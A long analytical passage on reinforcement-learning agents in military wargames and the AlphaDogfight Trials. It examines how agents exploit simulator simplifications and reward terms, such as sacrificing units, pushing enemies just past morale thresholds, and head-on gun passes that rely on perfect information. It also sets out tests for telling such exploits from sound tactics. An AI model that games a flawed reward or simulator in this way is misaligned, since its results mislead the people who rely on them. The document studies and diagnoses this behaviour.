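Defenders who break at 30 percent losses therefore hold for about 30 percent as long as defenders who never break. The two percentages nearly match because the attackers lose only one or two units, so they destroy about ten defenders an hour throughout. Red then has the pass, although the 14 survivors might be able to delay it again from another position.

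If the army needs 90 minutes to escape, a rear guard of 15 units is enough when soldiers never break. With a 30 percent breakpoint, those 15 would leave after 27 minutes, and holding for 90 minutes would take 49 units. Blue loses about 15 units in 90 minutes with either force, because its losses depend mainly on how long Red shoots at it. An agent trained without breakpoints will therefore leave 15 units behind to die, since a larger rear guard saves nobody and keeps 34 more units from other work. If real units would break, this strategy works only in the simulator.

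Helmbold says that annihilation is quite rare except where retreat is impossible, and that even trapped defenders normally surrender first. Some real units do fight to the end, and he lists defenders who lost 97 percent of their force at the Alamo and 100 percent on Iwo Jima.

### The price of a lost unit

The Army Research Laboratory's agents learned to sacrifice units for a higher final score, despite a penalty for losses. Goecks and colleagues warn that a human commander might not accept such sacrifices, but they found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals in the reward.

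A penalty for losses that is large enough to prevent needless sacrifices can also deter an agent from attempting the mission. In the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, Blue gains 10 points for crossing the wadi and 10 for each Red unit it destroys, and loses 10 for each Blue unit lost. Suppose an attack gets Blue across, destroys four Red units and loses three Blue ones. It earns 10 + 40 − 30 = 20 points. If the designers double the penalty for losses, the same attack earns −10, and an agent that expects this result does better by staying on its own bank.

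The same problem is more severe for the rear guard. Each unit lost adds about six minutes of delay. An agent whose soldiers never break should let the whole rear guard die if the reward for that delay is slightly more than the penalty for losing a unit, and shouldn't defend the pass at all if the reward is slightly less. A small change in the penalty can therefore switch the agent between these extremes.

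Leaving morale out of the simulator and setting a low penalty for casualties can produce similar behavior, but they need different fixes. The table shows the agent's best choice if a 90-minute delay earns 10 points, a shorter delay earns nothing and the units have no other use.

| | Losing a unit costs 0.5 points | Losing a unit costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Units never break | leaves 15, loses nearly all | leaves none |
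| Units break at 30% losses | leaves 49, loses about 15 | leaves none |

Adding a breakpoint changes how many units the agent needs for the rear guard. Even in a simulator with perfect morale rules, the agent would still sacrifice those units if the penalty for losing them were low enough. Raising that penalty changes whether the delay is worth losing 15 units.

Goecks and colleagues' finding doesn't show that missing morale caused the sacrifices, and human commanders sometimes sacrifice units too. To test whether it did, researchers could add breakpoints to the simulator, keep the reward unchanged and see whether the policy still wins. The StarCraft II setup may have both problems. Its reward has no penalty for damage, so the agent loses no reward when a company is reduced to its last few points of health, and the company can keep fighting.

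### When real units break

Any repair needs a realistic breakpoint, but historians and modelers have not found one. Under a US Army field manual from the 1960s, a defending battalion was almost certain to break at around 40 percent casualties, and an attacking one was almost certain to halt at around 20 percent. Many models then applied a breakpoint of 30 or 40 percent to units of any size. The Dupuy Institute has been unable to trace the rule's origin.

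The first major study had already rejected a fixed percentage. Dorothy Clark examined 43 battalions in 1954 and found that casualties were probably not the main reason they broke. Fifteen had lost more than 40 percent of their people before breaking. Her sample is weak evidence about panic, however, because she used battalions that had withdrawn under orders. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is A Breakpoint?* (2018) quotes her explanation that she found only five cases of a defense collapsing, four from the same engagement, and discarded all five as unrepresentative.

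Robert McQuie, an Army analyst, found much lower losses in 1987. He studied 80 engagements from 1941 to 1982, and the Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) reproduces his list of why forces abandoned an attack or defense in 52 of them:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Envelopment, encirclement or penetration | 33% |
| Neighboring friendly unit withdrew | 13% |
| Enemy surprise | 8% |
| Enemy took key terrain | 6% |
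| Enemy received reinforcements | 4% |
| Casualties or equipment losses | 10% |
| Heavy artillery or air attack | 2% |
| No reserves left | 12% |
| Truce or surrender | 6% |
| Supply shortage, weather or orders | 6% |

In most cases, the force quit before its casualties reached 10 percent. If the rear guard at the pass quit at 10 percent casualties, it would hold for only about 12 minutes.

McQuie and Clark may disagree partly because they studied different things. In a large force, many people are far from the fighting, so its front-line companies can suffer ruinous losses while the force's total losses are still low. Studies also define a broken unit differently. Clark counted a battalion as broken when it could no longer carry out its mission, whereas a later study by Dupuy and his colleagues counted any change of posture that the enemy forced, such as from attack to defense. Commanders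 can also misjudge their own troops and withdraw a unit that could have held much longer.

Helmbold tested the hypothesis of random breakpoints against 1,080 historical battles. His basic model assumed that the two sides draw their breakpoints independently, that the same break curves apply generally and that a fixed relationship connects the two sides' losses. In battles the attacker won, a 10 percent loss for the attacker corresponded to roughly 20 percent for the defender. If the relationship were fixed, a 10 percent loss for the defender would correspond to 5 percent for the attacker in battles the defender won. It actually corresponded to about 20 percent, and Helmbold called the hypothesis untenable.

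The test rejects the three assumptions together, so breakpoints may not be the only problem. Helmbold got closer to the data by letting the relationship between losses depend on who won, but a simulator can't use that rule to decide the winner. He also let the ratio of losses vary randomly between battles, but his calculated results still didn't reproduce the gap between winners and losers.

His averages also show why one threshold won't fit every battle. Where both sides could withdraw fairly easily, the losing side lost an average of 15.8 percent and the winning side 7.7 percent. Where one side was surrounded or otherwise couldn't withdraw easily, the averages were 28.6 and 14.0 percent. These figures may overstate the losses at the moment of breaking, because historical totals sometimes include soldiers killed while fleeing or after surrendering.

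The Dupuy Institute's *Unstructured Comments on “The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance”* (2023) quotes a 1986 study's conclusion that losses affect a unit's willingness to fight, but in a way that "defies precise definition." This supports including morale in a simulator but doesn't provide a number for modeling the effect.

### How badly soldiers shoot in battle

Soldiers who stay in the fight still perform much worse than they do in firing-range tests. David Rowland, a British defense analyst, found that small arms in historical battles had only one-seventh to one-tenth of their theoretical effectiveness. Dupuy noticed that one-seventh is close to US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15 percent of American infantry fired their weapons in combat. But Marshall lacked solid data, and Rowland's article did not try to explain the loss, so the similar figures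 don't prove that most soldiers failed to shoot.

In the combat data in *Small Arms, Small Data* (Salt, 2016), shooters' angular error grew as the enemy came closer. The trend line for combat implies that shots typically miss by 3 meters at both 100 and 20 meters. Modelers generally assume instead that angular error stays the same at any range, which makes hits much easier up close.

For a target half a meter square, Salt's trend lines imply these chances of a hit with each shot:

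| Distance | Figures used by modelers | Combat data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 m | 44% | 0.4% |

In the modelers' figures, a shot is about 12 times as likely to hit from 20 meters as from 100, but in the combat data, getting closer doesn't help. An agent trained with the modelers' figures would learn to get as close as it could before shooting, provided that the enemy didn't shoot first.

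These percentages are rough because Salt had only 22 data points from combat and 13 from models. Much of the combat data came from close fighting in Vietnam and Malaya, often with poor visibility. Salt tentatively attributes most of the effect to hasty shooting under stress, but vegetation, darkness and briefly visible targets may contribute. Multiplying the hit rate by one-seventh at every distance would still reward the agent for getting close.

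### Pushing an enemy just past the threshold

A morale rule can create a new fidelity gap. Suppose an enemy under C-WAM's rule has four brigades, each with a strength of 100. An agent that does 51 points of damage to each brigade, 204 in all, leaves all four at 49 percent strength and unable to attack. If it concentrated the same damage, it could remove two brigades and confine a third to defense, but the fourth could still attack. The agent therefore learns to spread its fire and then send its flank guards elsewhere. If each real brigade at 49 percent strength had an even chance of being able to attack, all four would be unable to attack only 6 percent of the time.

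Clark's data can also be used to check the 40 percent rule. Of her 43 battalions, 28 (about 65 percent) broke before losing more than 40 percent. If an agent's plan needs three enemy battalions to break by that point, and each has an independent 65 percent chance of doing so, the plan works about 28 percent of the time. The true figure could be lower because Clark included only battalions that eventually broke.

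An agent could also exploit the rule with its own troops by keeping a brigade attacking until it had 51 percent of its strength left, since the brigade would obey every order until then. Drawing the breakpoint at random would encourage the agent to leave a margin, but the average breakpoint could still be wrong.

Based on McQuie's list, the rule could depend on encirclement and neighboring units as well as losses, but an agent can exploit a crude version of this rule too. If a battalion withdraws whenever an enemy appears behind it, the agent can drive it off with a single scout car. A more careful rule would consider how strong the enemy force behind the battalion was and whether the battalion could still escape. None of these threshold exploits comes from a recorded training run.

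### Forces without crews

Uncrewed vehicles don't feel fear, so a simulator that doesn't model fear may represent them fairly well. Fifteen of them might really hold the pass for 90 minutes, which would make the small rear guard a sound plan.

But most of the reasons on McQuie's list don't mention fear. Enemy maneuver, missing reserves and supply shortages account for 78 percent of them, and any of these could make it pointless for machines to stay. An encircled drone unit can run out of ammunition, and jamming can cut it off from its operators. The list is imperfect evidence about machines because human commanders made the decisions, and fear may have influenced how they judged an encirclement. A headquarters could order machines to fight on where it would have withdrawn soldiers.

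Poor accuracy also has causes other than nerves. Smoke, vegetation and briefly exposed targets could spoil a machine's aim, and a damaged sensor or track could stop it from fighting before the simulator counts it as destroyed.

The reward still determines how heavily losses count. Losing a cheap drone may be acceptable, and ignoring collision risk in a simulated dogfight matters less if the real aircraft has no pilot. But if a force mixes crewed and uncrewed units and the reward penalizes their losses equally, the agent has no incentive to send the uncrewed units first.

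The enemy may still have human soldiers, too. In some TigerClaw battles, Red followed an all-out attack setting that StarCraft II's map editor calls "suicide." An agent trained against such an enemy learns to destroy every unit, even when real soldiers would have retreated or surrendered much earlier.

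## Several gaps at once in the AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to see whether AI could learn dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft. The simulated F-16s flew much like real ones, but the agents always received the enemy's exact position, and the guns fired no bullets. The winning agent specialized in an attack that benefited from both simplifications. The agents also had little reason to avoid collisions.

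### Eight teams and an F-16 pilot

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. The laboratory's own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), lists eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. In November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents built by the laboratory. The teams' agents first fought each other in a scrimmage in May 2020, and the final took place online from August 18 to 20.

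Heron Systems won the trials with 30 employees, according to Aviation Today. On the last day, its agent beat Aurora's by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron against other programs.

Heron's agent then fought an Air Force F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with replica controls. The agent won all five fights, which started from neutral positions. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the wins to aggressive, precise maneuvers that the pilot couldn't match. In the first four fights, the agent won quickly at the merge, where the two aircraft meet and pass each other.

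Five fights are a small sample. If they were independent, an agent that won only 55 percent of its fights would still win five in a row about 5 percent of the time. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent, like Heron's, beat an instructor pilot 5–0, and that it was one of four agents to win such a match. The advantage over human pilots therefore probably came from something the agents shared.

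### A detailed aircraft with a simple gun

Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's agent, report that the simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight model, to calculate how an F-16 moves and rotates in three dimensions. An agent used the same controls as a pilot (ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle) and could adjust them 50 times a second.

The simulator modeled sensing much more crudely. It gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise.

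The gun was a cone extending from the aircraft's nose. The cone was 2 degrees wide, so an agent had to point its nose within 1 degree of the opponent. While the opponent was in the cone at a distance of d feet, it lost health at this rate:

damage per second = (3000 − d) ÷ 2500 if d is between 500 and 3000, and 0 otherwise

Each aircraft started with a health of 1 and lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

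The cone's sides are as sharp as the edge of a cookie-cutter sensor's circle, but damage fades smoothly to zero at the far end. As the range closes, damage rises to its maximum of 1 per second at 500 feet, then drops to zero at 499. An agent therefore gains most by holding its aim until just before it crosses that limit.

The simulator tracked fuel, but Pope and colleagues do not list ammunition among the quantities it reported. A real F-16 carries about 500 rounds and fires about 100 a second, enough for roughly five seconds of fire. Pope and colleagues also do not mention collisions among the ways a fight could end. Lockheed's team penalized one of its policies for getting too close, but only to keep it from overshooting an opponent it was chasing.

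The environment's reward also favored early attacks. It was the opponent's damage averaged over the full 300 seconds, or zero if the agent died. An agent that destroyed an undamaged opponent after 20 seconds would receive about 0.93, compared with 0.33 after 200 seconds. The teams could train with other rewards, and Lockheed's team did.

### One head-on pass

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of v feet per second, and one keeps the other in its cone all the way from 3,000 to 500 feet. The total damage is the rate at each distance, added up over the time spent there:

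total damage = (1 ÷ v) × ∫ (3000 − d) ÷ 2500 dd, from 500 to 3000 = 1250 ÷ v

At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, or about 440 knots for each aircraft, the pass takes 1.7 seconds and removes 0.83 of an undamaged opponent's health, leaving 0.17. One pass can destroy that opponent only if the closing speed is 1,250 feet per second or less.

The table gives the damage for several closing speeds, depending on how long the attacker holds its aim. A value of 1 or more destroys an undamaged opponent.

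| Closing speed (ft/s) | Aim held to 500 ft | Aim held to 800 ft | Aim held to 1,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1,200 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 1,500 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 1,800 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The opponent has the same gun. If both aim perfectly, both survive a pass at 1,500 feet per second with 17% of their health, but both die at 1,200 feet per second. An agent can win the exchange only by keeping its nose on target for more of the pass than the opponent does.

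Holding it longer is especially valuable because half the damage comes in the last 730 feet. But an aircraft on a collision course that keeps firing until the range is 500 feet has only a third of a second left before impact at this speed. Even if it began a 9 g turn instantly, it would move only about 16 feet sideways in that time, roughly half an F-16's wingspan. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before veering away.

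### How Heron beat Lockheed in the final

The final between Heron and Lockheed Martin depended heavily on how the agents behaved at the end of each pass. Pope and colleagues found that their Lockheed Martin agent made 7 percent more gun attacks than Heron's, but from farther away on average, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, the Lockheed Martin agent tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking head-on.

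Breaking off at 800 feet gives up 23 percent of the possible damage. At a closing speed of 1,200 feet per second, an agent that held its aim to 500 feet would destroy its opponent, while one that stopped at 800 would leave its opponent with 19 percent of its health. Most of the real fights ended similarly, with Lockheed's agent dying in the first exchange and Heron's surviving with very little health.

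Pope and colleagues suspect that their agent learned to break off because they had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten during training. With that much health, a full pass at 1,500 feet per second removes only 8 percent of it, so a good position for the next attack matters more. They had also given no reward for finishing off a weakened opponent. When their agent survived the first exchange in the final, it generally got into a commanding position.

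This was an accidental test of how much the tactic depended on the gun. The two agents differed in many other ways, but the result suggests that the head-on attack works only when the gun can end a fight within a pass or two. If the organizers had also used a weaker gun in the final, Lockheed's more cautious agent might have won more often.

Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, told Aviation Today that it adjusted its controls only about 10 times a second, while most rivals seemed to use about 50. Faster control therefore doesn't explain Heron's victory. Bell thought the agent's smoother flying made it easier to keep an opponent in the cone.

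### A shot that pilots don't practice

Military training generally forbids forward-quarter shots, which are gun attacks from in front of the target, including head-on ones. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a manual for its T-45 training jet, prohibits head-on gun attacks, sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking a target with the gun and requires pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, 36 percent of the damage in a full pass came from distances below that minimum range.

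The rules exist mainly because of the risk of a collision. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* explains that two pilots who point their aircraft at each other to shoot could easily collide. The Center for Public Integrity adds that a pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine, a danger that also exists in combat. The simulated fight stopped when an aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to get past the wreckage. At a closing speed of 1,200 feet per second, a full pass destroys the opponent at about 550 feet, less than half a second before the winner would reach it.

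The squadron commander also considers the shot unlikely to hit. In a typical head-on merge, the pilot has about three seconds to judge the target's range and direction of movement, aim far enough ahead of it and shoot, while avoiding a collision.

The simulator left out the need to aim ahead of a moving target. If shells take half a second to reach a target 2,000 feet away that is crossing the nose at 200 feet per second, the pilot has to aim 100 feet in front of it, or nearly 3 degrees. In the simulator, that aim would do no damage because the target would be outside the cone, while pointing straight at the target would do damage. On an exactly head-on pass, the pilot would barely need to aim ahead, but a small change of course by either aircraft could still spoil the shot.

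The formula also gives a shot from the front the same damage as a shot from behind at the same distance. An agent 1,000 feet behind its opponent does 0.8 damage per second and would destroy it in 1.25 seconds. But the agent has to outmaneuver its opponent to get behind it, while two aircraft that start on equal terms can attack head-on almost immediately.

### Fifteen attacks to none

The squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Heron's agent and none by the pilot, Banger, over their five fights. An attack was valid if the shooter met the simulator's conditions for doing damage, whether or not a real gun would have hit.

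The count is still striking because both sides had the same gun. Whenever the agent attacked head-on, Banger had a chance to point his own aircraft at it, but he never scored. The average of three attacks per fight suggests that ammunition was only a small part of the agent's advantage. If every attack had lasted a full 1.7 seconds, the agent would have fired for about five seconds per fight, roughly as long as a real F-16's ammunition lasts.

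Banger thought that his training had held him back. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the final, he says he may be uncomfortable flying where he could hit another aircraft or taking a shot from in front, and that the AI would exploit this. However, Col. Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's program manager, said that both aircraft routinely violated the training limits.

The virtual-reality setup also affected the fights. The laboratory designed Banger's display to give him the same information as the agent, including distance and closing speed, along with an icon that showed where to look when the opponent was out of sight. But he had to read the display while flying, while the agent received exact numbers. Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, that the headset put the pilot at a disadvantage.

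Banger also felt none of the physical strain of hard turns in the simulator. In the fifth fight, he abandoned his usual tactics, turned away from the first head-on passes and took the fight down toward the minimum altitude in long turns at 9 g. The squadron commander writes that he once held 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, then went home and took a nap.

Banger was also trying to find a weakness in the agent. According to Bell, Heron's agents had flown below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had since trained them to stop, and the agent won the fifth fight as well.

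### An artifact of the rules or a real skill

Javorsek, also a co-author of the Lockheed paper, told Verdict after the final that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. He noted some peculiar behavior in the fights but didn't identify an artifact. Fortune (2020) quotes him as saying that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers," and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

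The exact information is a strong candidate for such an artifact, because the agent needed it most at the ranges where the gun did the most damage. In an example with invented numbers, the agent's estimate of the opponent's position has a constantly changing random error with a standard deviation of 20 feet both sideways and vertically. If the agent points its nose exactly at the estimated position, the opponent is in the cone 97 percent of the time at 3,000 feet, but only 32 percent at 1,000 feet and 9 percent at 500. The damage from a full pass at 1,500 feet per second falls from 0.83 to 0.39. An agent could recover some of this loss by averaging successive readings.

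DeMay and colleagues call perfect information an unrealistic feature of the contest. Aviation Today reports that Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons School who commented on the final, described the agent's aim as "superhuman" but also warned that perfect information was unrealistic.

Others saw a useful skill in the same behavior. Banger told Aviation Week that he trusted the AI's fine control of the aircraft, and that in combat he would love an autonomous system to take the shot from in front. The squadron commander considered the agent's perfect information an important caveat, but still expected that an AI with the data in his own cockpit could take a valid missile shot faster than he could.

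Bell argued that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective. He told Sandboxx News that the agent would attack at a neutral merge if it estimated a 51 percent chance of a kill, and that Heron could make it more cautious. If the other 49 percent meant losing the aircraft, about five of every ten aircraft that took that chance once would be lost. Heron's agent did much better against the other programs, winning 93 percent of the fights by the Center for Public Integrity's count.

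Both readings can be true. Precise pointing is probably a real skill, though how much of it carries over outside the simulator depends on the sensors. The formula that rewarded using that skill in a head-on pass left out aiming ahead of the target, debris and collisions. Bell told Aviation Week that Heron's agent had fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 others, which made it robust against different opponents. But this training couldn't correct for what the formula left out, because all the agents fought under the same rules.

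Correcting one rule at a time might also leave the tactic in place. An ammunition limit would still allow about three full passes. A collision rule would discourage the closest approaches, but an agent that broke off at 1,000 feet would still do 64 percent of the damage. A more realistic gun would probably matter most, as the effect of Lockheed's tenfold increase in health suggests.

Researchers still use simple gun zones. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines JSBSim's detailed flight model with a zone in which an aircraft has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed at every simulation step. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so an aircraft that spends 0.05 seconds in the zone has a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, chance of surviving. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, it would lose at most 5 percent of its health in that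 time. Although the newer gun has random outcomes, an agent can treat a brief moment of good aim as a certain kill.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA's next program, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA would not say which side won.

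The flights used real aerodynamics instead of simulated ones. An agent that relied on an error in the flight model could have failed in them, so they are good evidence that AI can control a fighter in close maneuvers. But the flight model was already the most detailed part of the AlphaDogfight simulator.

They provide much less evidence about Heron's gun attack, because the reported passes stopped before the distances that had made it so effective. Under the contest's formula, only 16 percent of the damage in a full pass comes from beyond 2,000 feet.

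The X-62A's agent also still had unusually good information. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received data from the opposing aircraft itself instead of detecting it with sensors. A real enemy wouldn't send its position. Search lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the setup lacked.

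In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, describes dogfighting as a problem to solve so that researchers could begin testing AI in the air. The flights were not meant to settle the dispute over head-on attacks.

AI agents have since begun flying more ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of aircraft from the VENOM program, fitted with a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors. According to Search, the plan is to build the agent's observations from the aircraft's own sensor data, which would remove the perfect information that Heron's agent had. But DARPA's next tests focus on teams of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, too far apart to use guns.

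## Telling an exploit from a discovery and repairing the simulator

Watching replays did not settle whether Heron's head-on attack was an exploit or a real skill. Experiments can give better evidence, and it makes sense to run the quickest ones first, since some take minutes and others take days.

### Testing a suspicious tactic

An investigation should still start with replays, preferably watched by people who know the job. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained an agent to command Red in RET, a fairly simple British combat simulator. The agent won 91 percent of its test battles, compared with 27 percent for a human user's plan. Replays and heatmaps of the aircraft's positions helped explain why. Red's fighters gathered in the southwest, where they shot down strike aircraft heading for a satellite ground station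 that gave Red regular views of the whole battlefield. The aircraft that had to destroy Blue's air defenses waited at the defenses' maximum range until they could attack together.

An officer would probably recognize guarding the station and attacking together as sound tactics. Waiting exactly at maximum range is more suspicious, because in RET a weapon's maximum range forms a sphere around the unit, and an aircraft just outside it may be perfectly safe.

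The next step is to identify the rule that the tactic seems to depend on, in this case the fixed missile range. Researchers can then change only that rule and rerun the same policy without retraining it. At the speed OpSim reached during training, 100 battles take about 75 seconds, while training a new agent takes 44 hours.

If the old policy does badly under the changed rule, it may have failed only because the new conditions were unfamiliar, so the researchers still need to retrain the agent under that rule. In an invented version of the battle, the agent wins 80 percent of the time and a scripted plan wins 60 percent. When testers let some of the defenders' missiles fly 10 percent farther, the scripted plan's win rate falls to 50 percent. The table shows four possible results for the agent.

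| Old policy wins | Retrained policy wins | Retrained agent's tactic | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | the same | the tactic doesn't depend on the fixed range |
| 35% | 70% | waits farther away, then attacks together | a sound idea, tuned too closely to the old rule |
| 35% | 70% | something different | the old tactic was model-only, but the agent has found another good one |
| 35% | 50% | no clear plan | the lead came from the fixed range, or the retraining failed |

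A RAND experiment shows that retraining can fail. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, had an agent fly an aircraft in StarCraft II and label two moving ground units as friend or foe. With an ideal sensor, the agent came close to the maximum score of 20 after about 50 hours of in-game training. They then trained it with a noisy sensor that was right half the time at a distance and more often close up. After 200 hours, its score was still below 10.

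However, when Walsh and colleagues added a module that recommended where to fly for the most informative view, the agent learned to observe both units despite the noise. A tester who saw only the failed run might have concluded that the task required an ideal sensor. Researchers should therefore try helping a struggling agent before they attribute its failure to the changed rule.

They also need enough test battles. With win rates near 50 percent and 100 battles for each policy, a lead of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 battles each, the figure is about 4 points.

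Changing one rule at a time can miss faults that have the same effect. Suppose a simulator's helicopters never refuel and its antiaircraft missiles are too weak. If either fault alone is enough to make a helicopter attack succeed, the attack will still succeed after testers fix one of them, and they may wrongly accept the tactic as sound. They would have to fix both at once to see that the attack depends on the faults.

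A tactic that survives these tests is worth trying in a second simulator whose developers made different simplifications. If the scripted plan wins 55 percent of battles there and the agent's tactic wins 68 percent, the case for the tactic is much stronger. If the tactic wins 45 percent, its earlier success depended on something that differs between the two programs, though not necessarily the missile range. If both programs leave out fuel, their agreement is no evidence that the tactic would work with limited fuel.

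Moving a trained policy to a second simulator is often difficult because simulators differ in their inputs and permitted orders. Researchers can instead write the tactic as a set of orders and run those in the second simulator.

### What the OpSim result still needs

The improvement in OpSim's TigerClaw battles was large enough to justify all of these tests. Blue lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 under the rule-based commander, whose rules military experts had based on doctrine. It destroyed 21 Red units for each unit it lost, up from about 1.4.

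Fighting only with the Abrams and Bradley companies and keeping weaker units away from the enemy is an ordinary tactic, but the size of the advantage is surprising.

Goecks and colleagues report part of the first check. They chose the version of the policy with the highest average reward for Blue, ran it in 100 test battles, described its tactic and showed the beginning and end of one battle. Running the policy again helps rule out luck in training, but not the possibility that it benefits from an error in OpSim, because the test battles would contain the same error. They do not report changing a rule, retraining the agent under a changed rule or trying the tactic in a second simulator.

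The researchers trained a separate agent for the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, so that version is not a second test of the OpSim tactic. They could script the tactic there, but the result would be weak evidence of how lethal a real Abrams company is, because they had set the units' damage and health partly to make the fight challenging.

Two changes to OpSim would be more informative. Researchers could reduce how far the Abrams and Bradley companies see unless scouts go ahead of them, since the agent may be relying on tanks that find their own targets too easily. They could also give Red a commander that drives around the armor to attack the companies behind it. Suppose either change raises Blue's losses under the rule-based commander from 4 units to 5. If the agent's losses rise from 0.4 to 1.5, its tactic is probably sound, at least in that respect. If they rise to 6, the agent was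 relying on the old rule or opponent.

Another useful test would be to have the rule-based commander hold back its weaker companies. If its losses then fell close to 0.4, the choice of companies would explain most of the result, and officers could judge a simple plan instead of a neural network. If its losses stayed near 4, the agent's advantage would have to come from something else, such as timing or position.

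### Unfamiliar maneuvers in a real aircraft

Have Remy, a US Air Force project, tested simulator-trained agents in real flight. Aerospace America reports that students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School worked throughout 2025 with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's research arm, to train agents that evade missiles. Skunk Works developed dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulations with randomized conditions. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, where students sat in the cockpit and watched them fly. At least five agents then flew the X-62A over California, in about six flights.

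The agents flew a real aircraft against a simulated missile. On each run, a crew member started an agent from a tablet, and the agent flew until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly flew the maneuvers he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but sometimes did things he didn't recognize as traditional missile evasion.

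In one case, the agent was trying to go left. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then dived. Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer who was on board for one of the tests, called his flight "extremely nauseating."

The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether behavior learned in simple, randomized simulations would carry over to a real aircraft, and they all agreed that it did. They said the project was not about whether the agents avoided every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) also reports successful transfer, over more than 100 test points. Students gave feedback on software that checked whether the agents flew as they had in simulation.

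The flights are therefore good evidence that the odd turn did not depend on an impossible aircraft. They are much weaker evidence that it would defeat a real missile, because they used the same simulated missile, including any flaws in it. The head of Skunk Works told reporters that the aircraft had responded in a "tactically appropriate way," according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Neither Lockheed Martin nor Aerospace America gives an evasion rate. To judge the turn, researchers could fly it and a conventional turn from the same starting positions against several missile models.

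It also matters whether engineers changed the agents between flights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says it is unclear whether the project repeated the cycle of training and flying or went through it once. Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate the flight behavior in simulation and send updates to the aircraft within hours. Such updates are useful for development, but flights after an update are a less independent test of the original training.

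Later flights replaced another simulated part with a real one, an infrared sensor pod. Agents aboard the X-62A used the pod's data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

### What each repair costs

Correcting a faulty rule closes the gap for every policy, including those nobody has trained yet. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues trained agents to command a battalion for work with the German Army. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), they consider changes to the simulation especially necessary for fixed boundaries such as no-go areas.

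But designers often don't know the correct rule, such as the level of losses at which soldiers break. A corrected simulator will also have other faults, as SMAC's developers learned after patching the shield exploit. If each training run takes five days, as in the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, finding and fixing five faults one after another takes at least 25 days. Developers should also repeat earlier tests after each fix, because a small change can have erratic effects in a large model.

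Penalizing the behavior is usually quicker than repairing the simulator, but the fault remains and the penalty must be large enough to outweigh what the agent gains. Chance and colleagues also trained an agent in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial wargame that several armed forces use. They deducted 10 points when a unit strayed too far from the battle, but victory earned an extra point for each step remaining out of 10,800. If later rewards are not discounted, one step outside the area would increase the agent's total reward whenever it brought victory more than 10 steps sooner. This is an inference from the reward values, not a report of recorded behavior.

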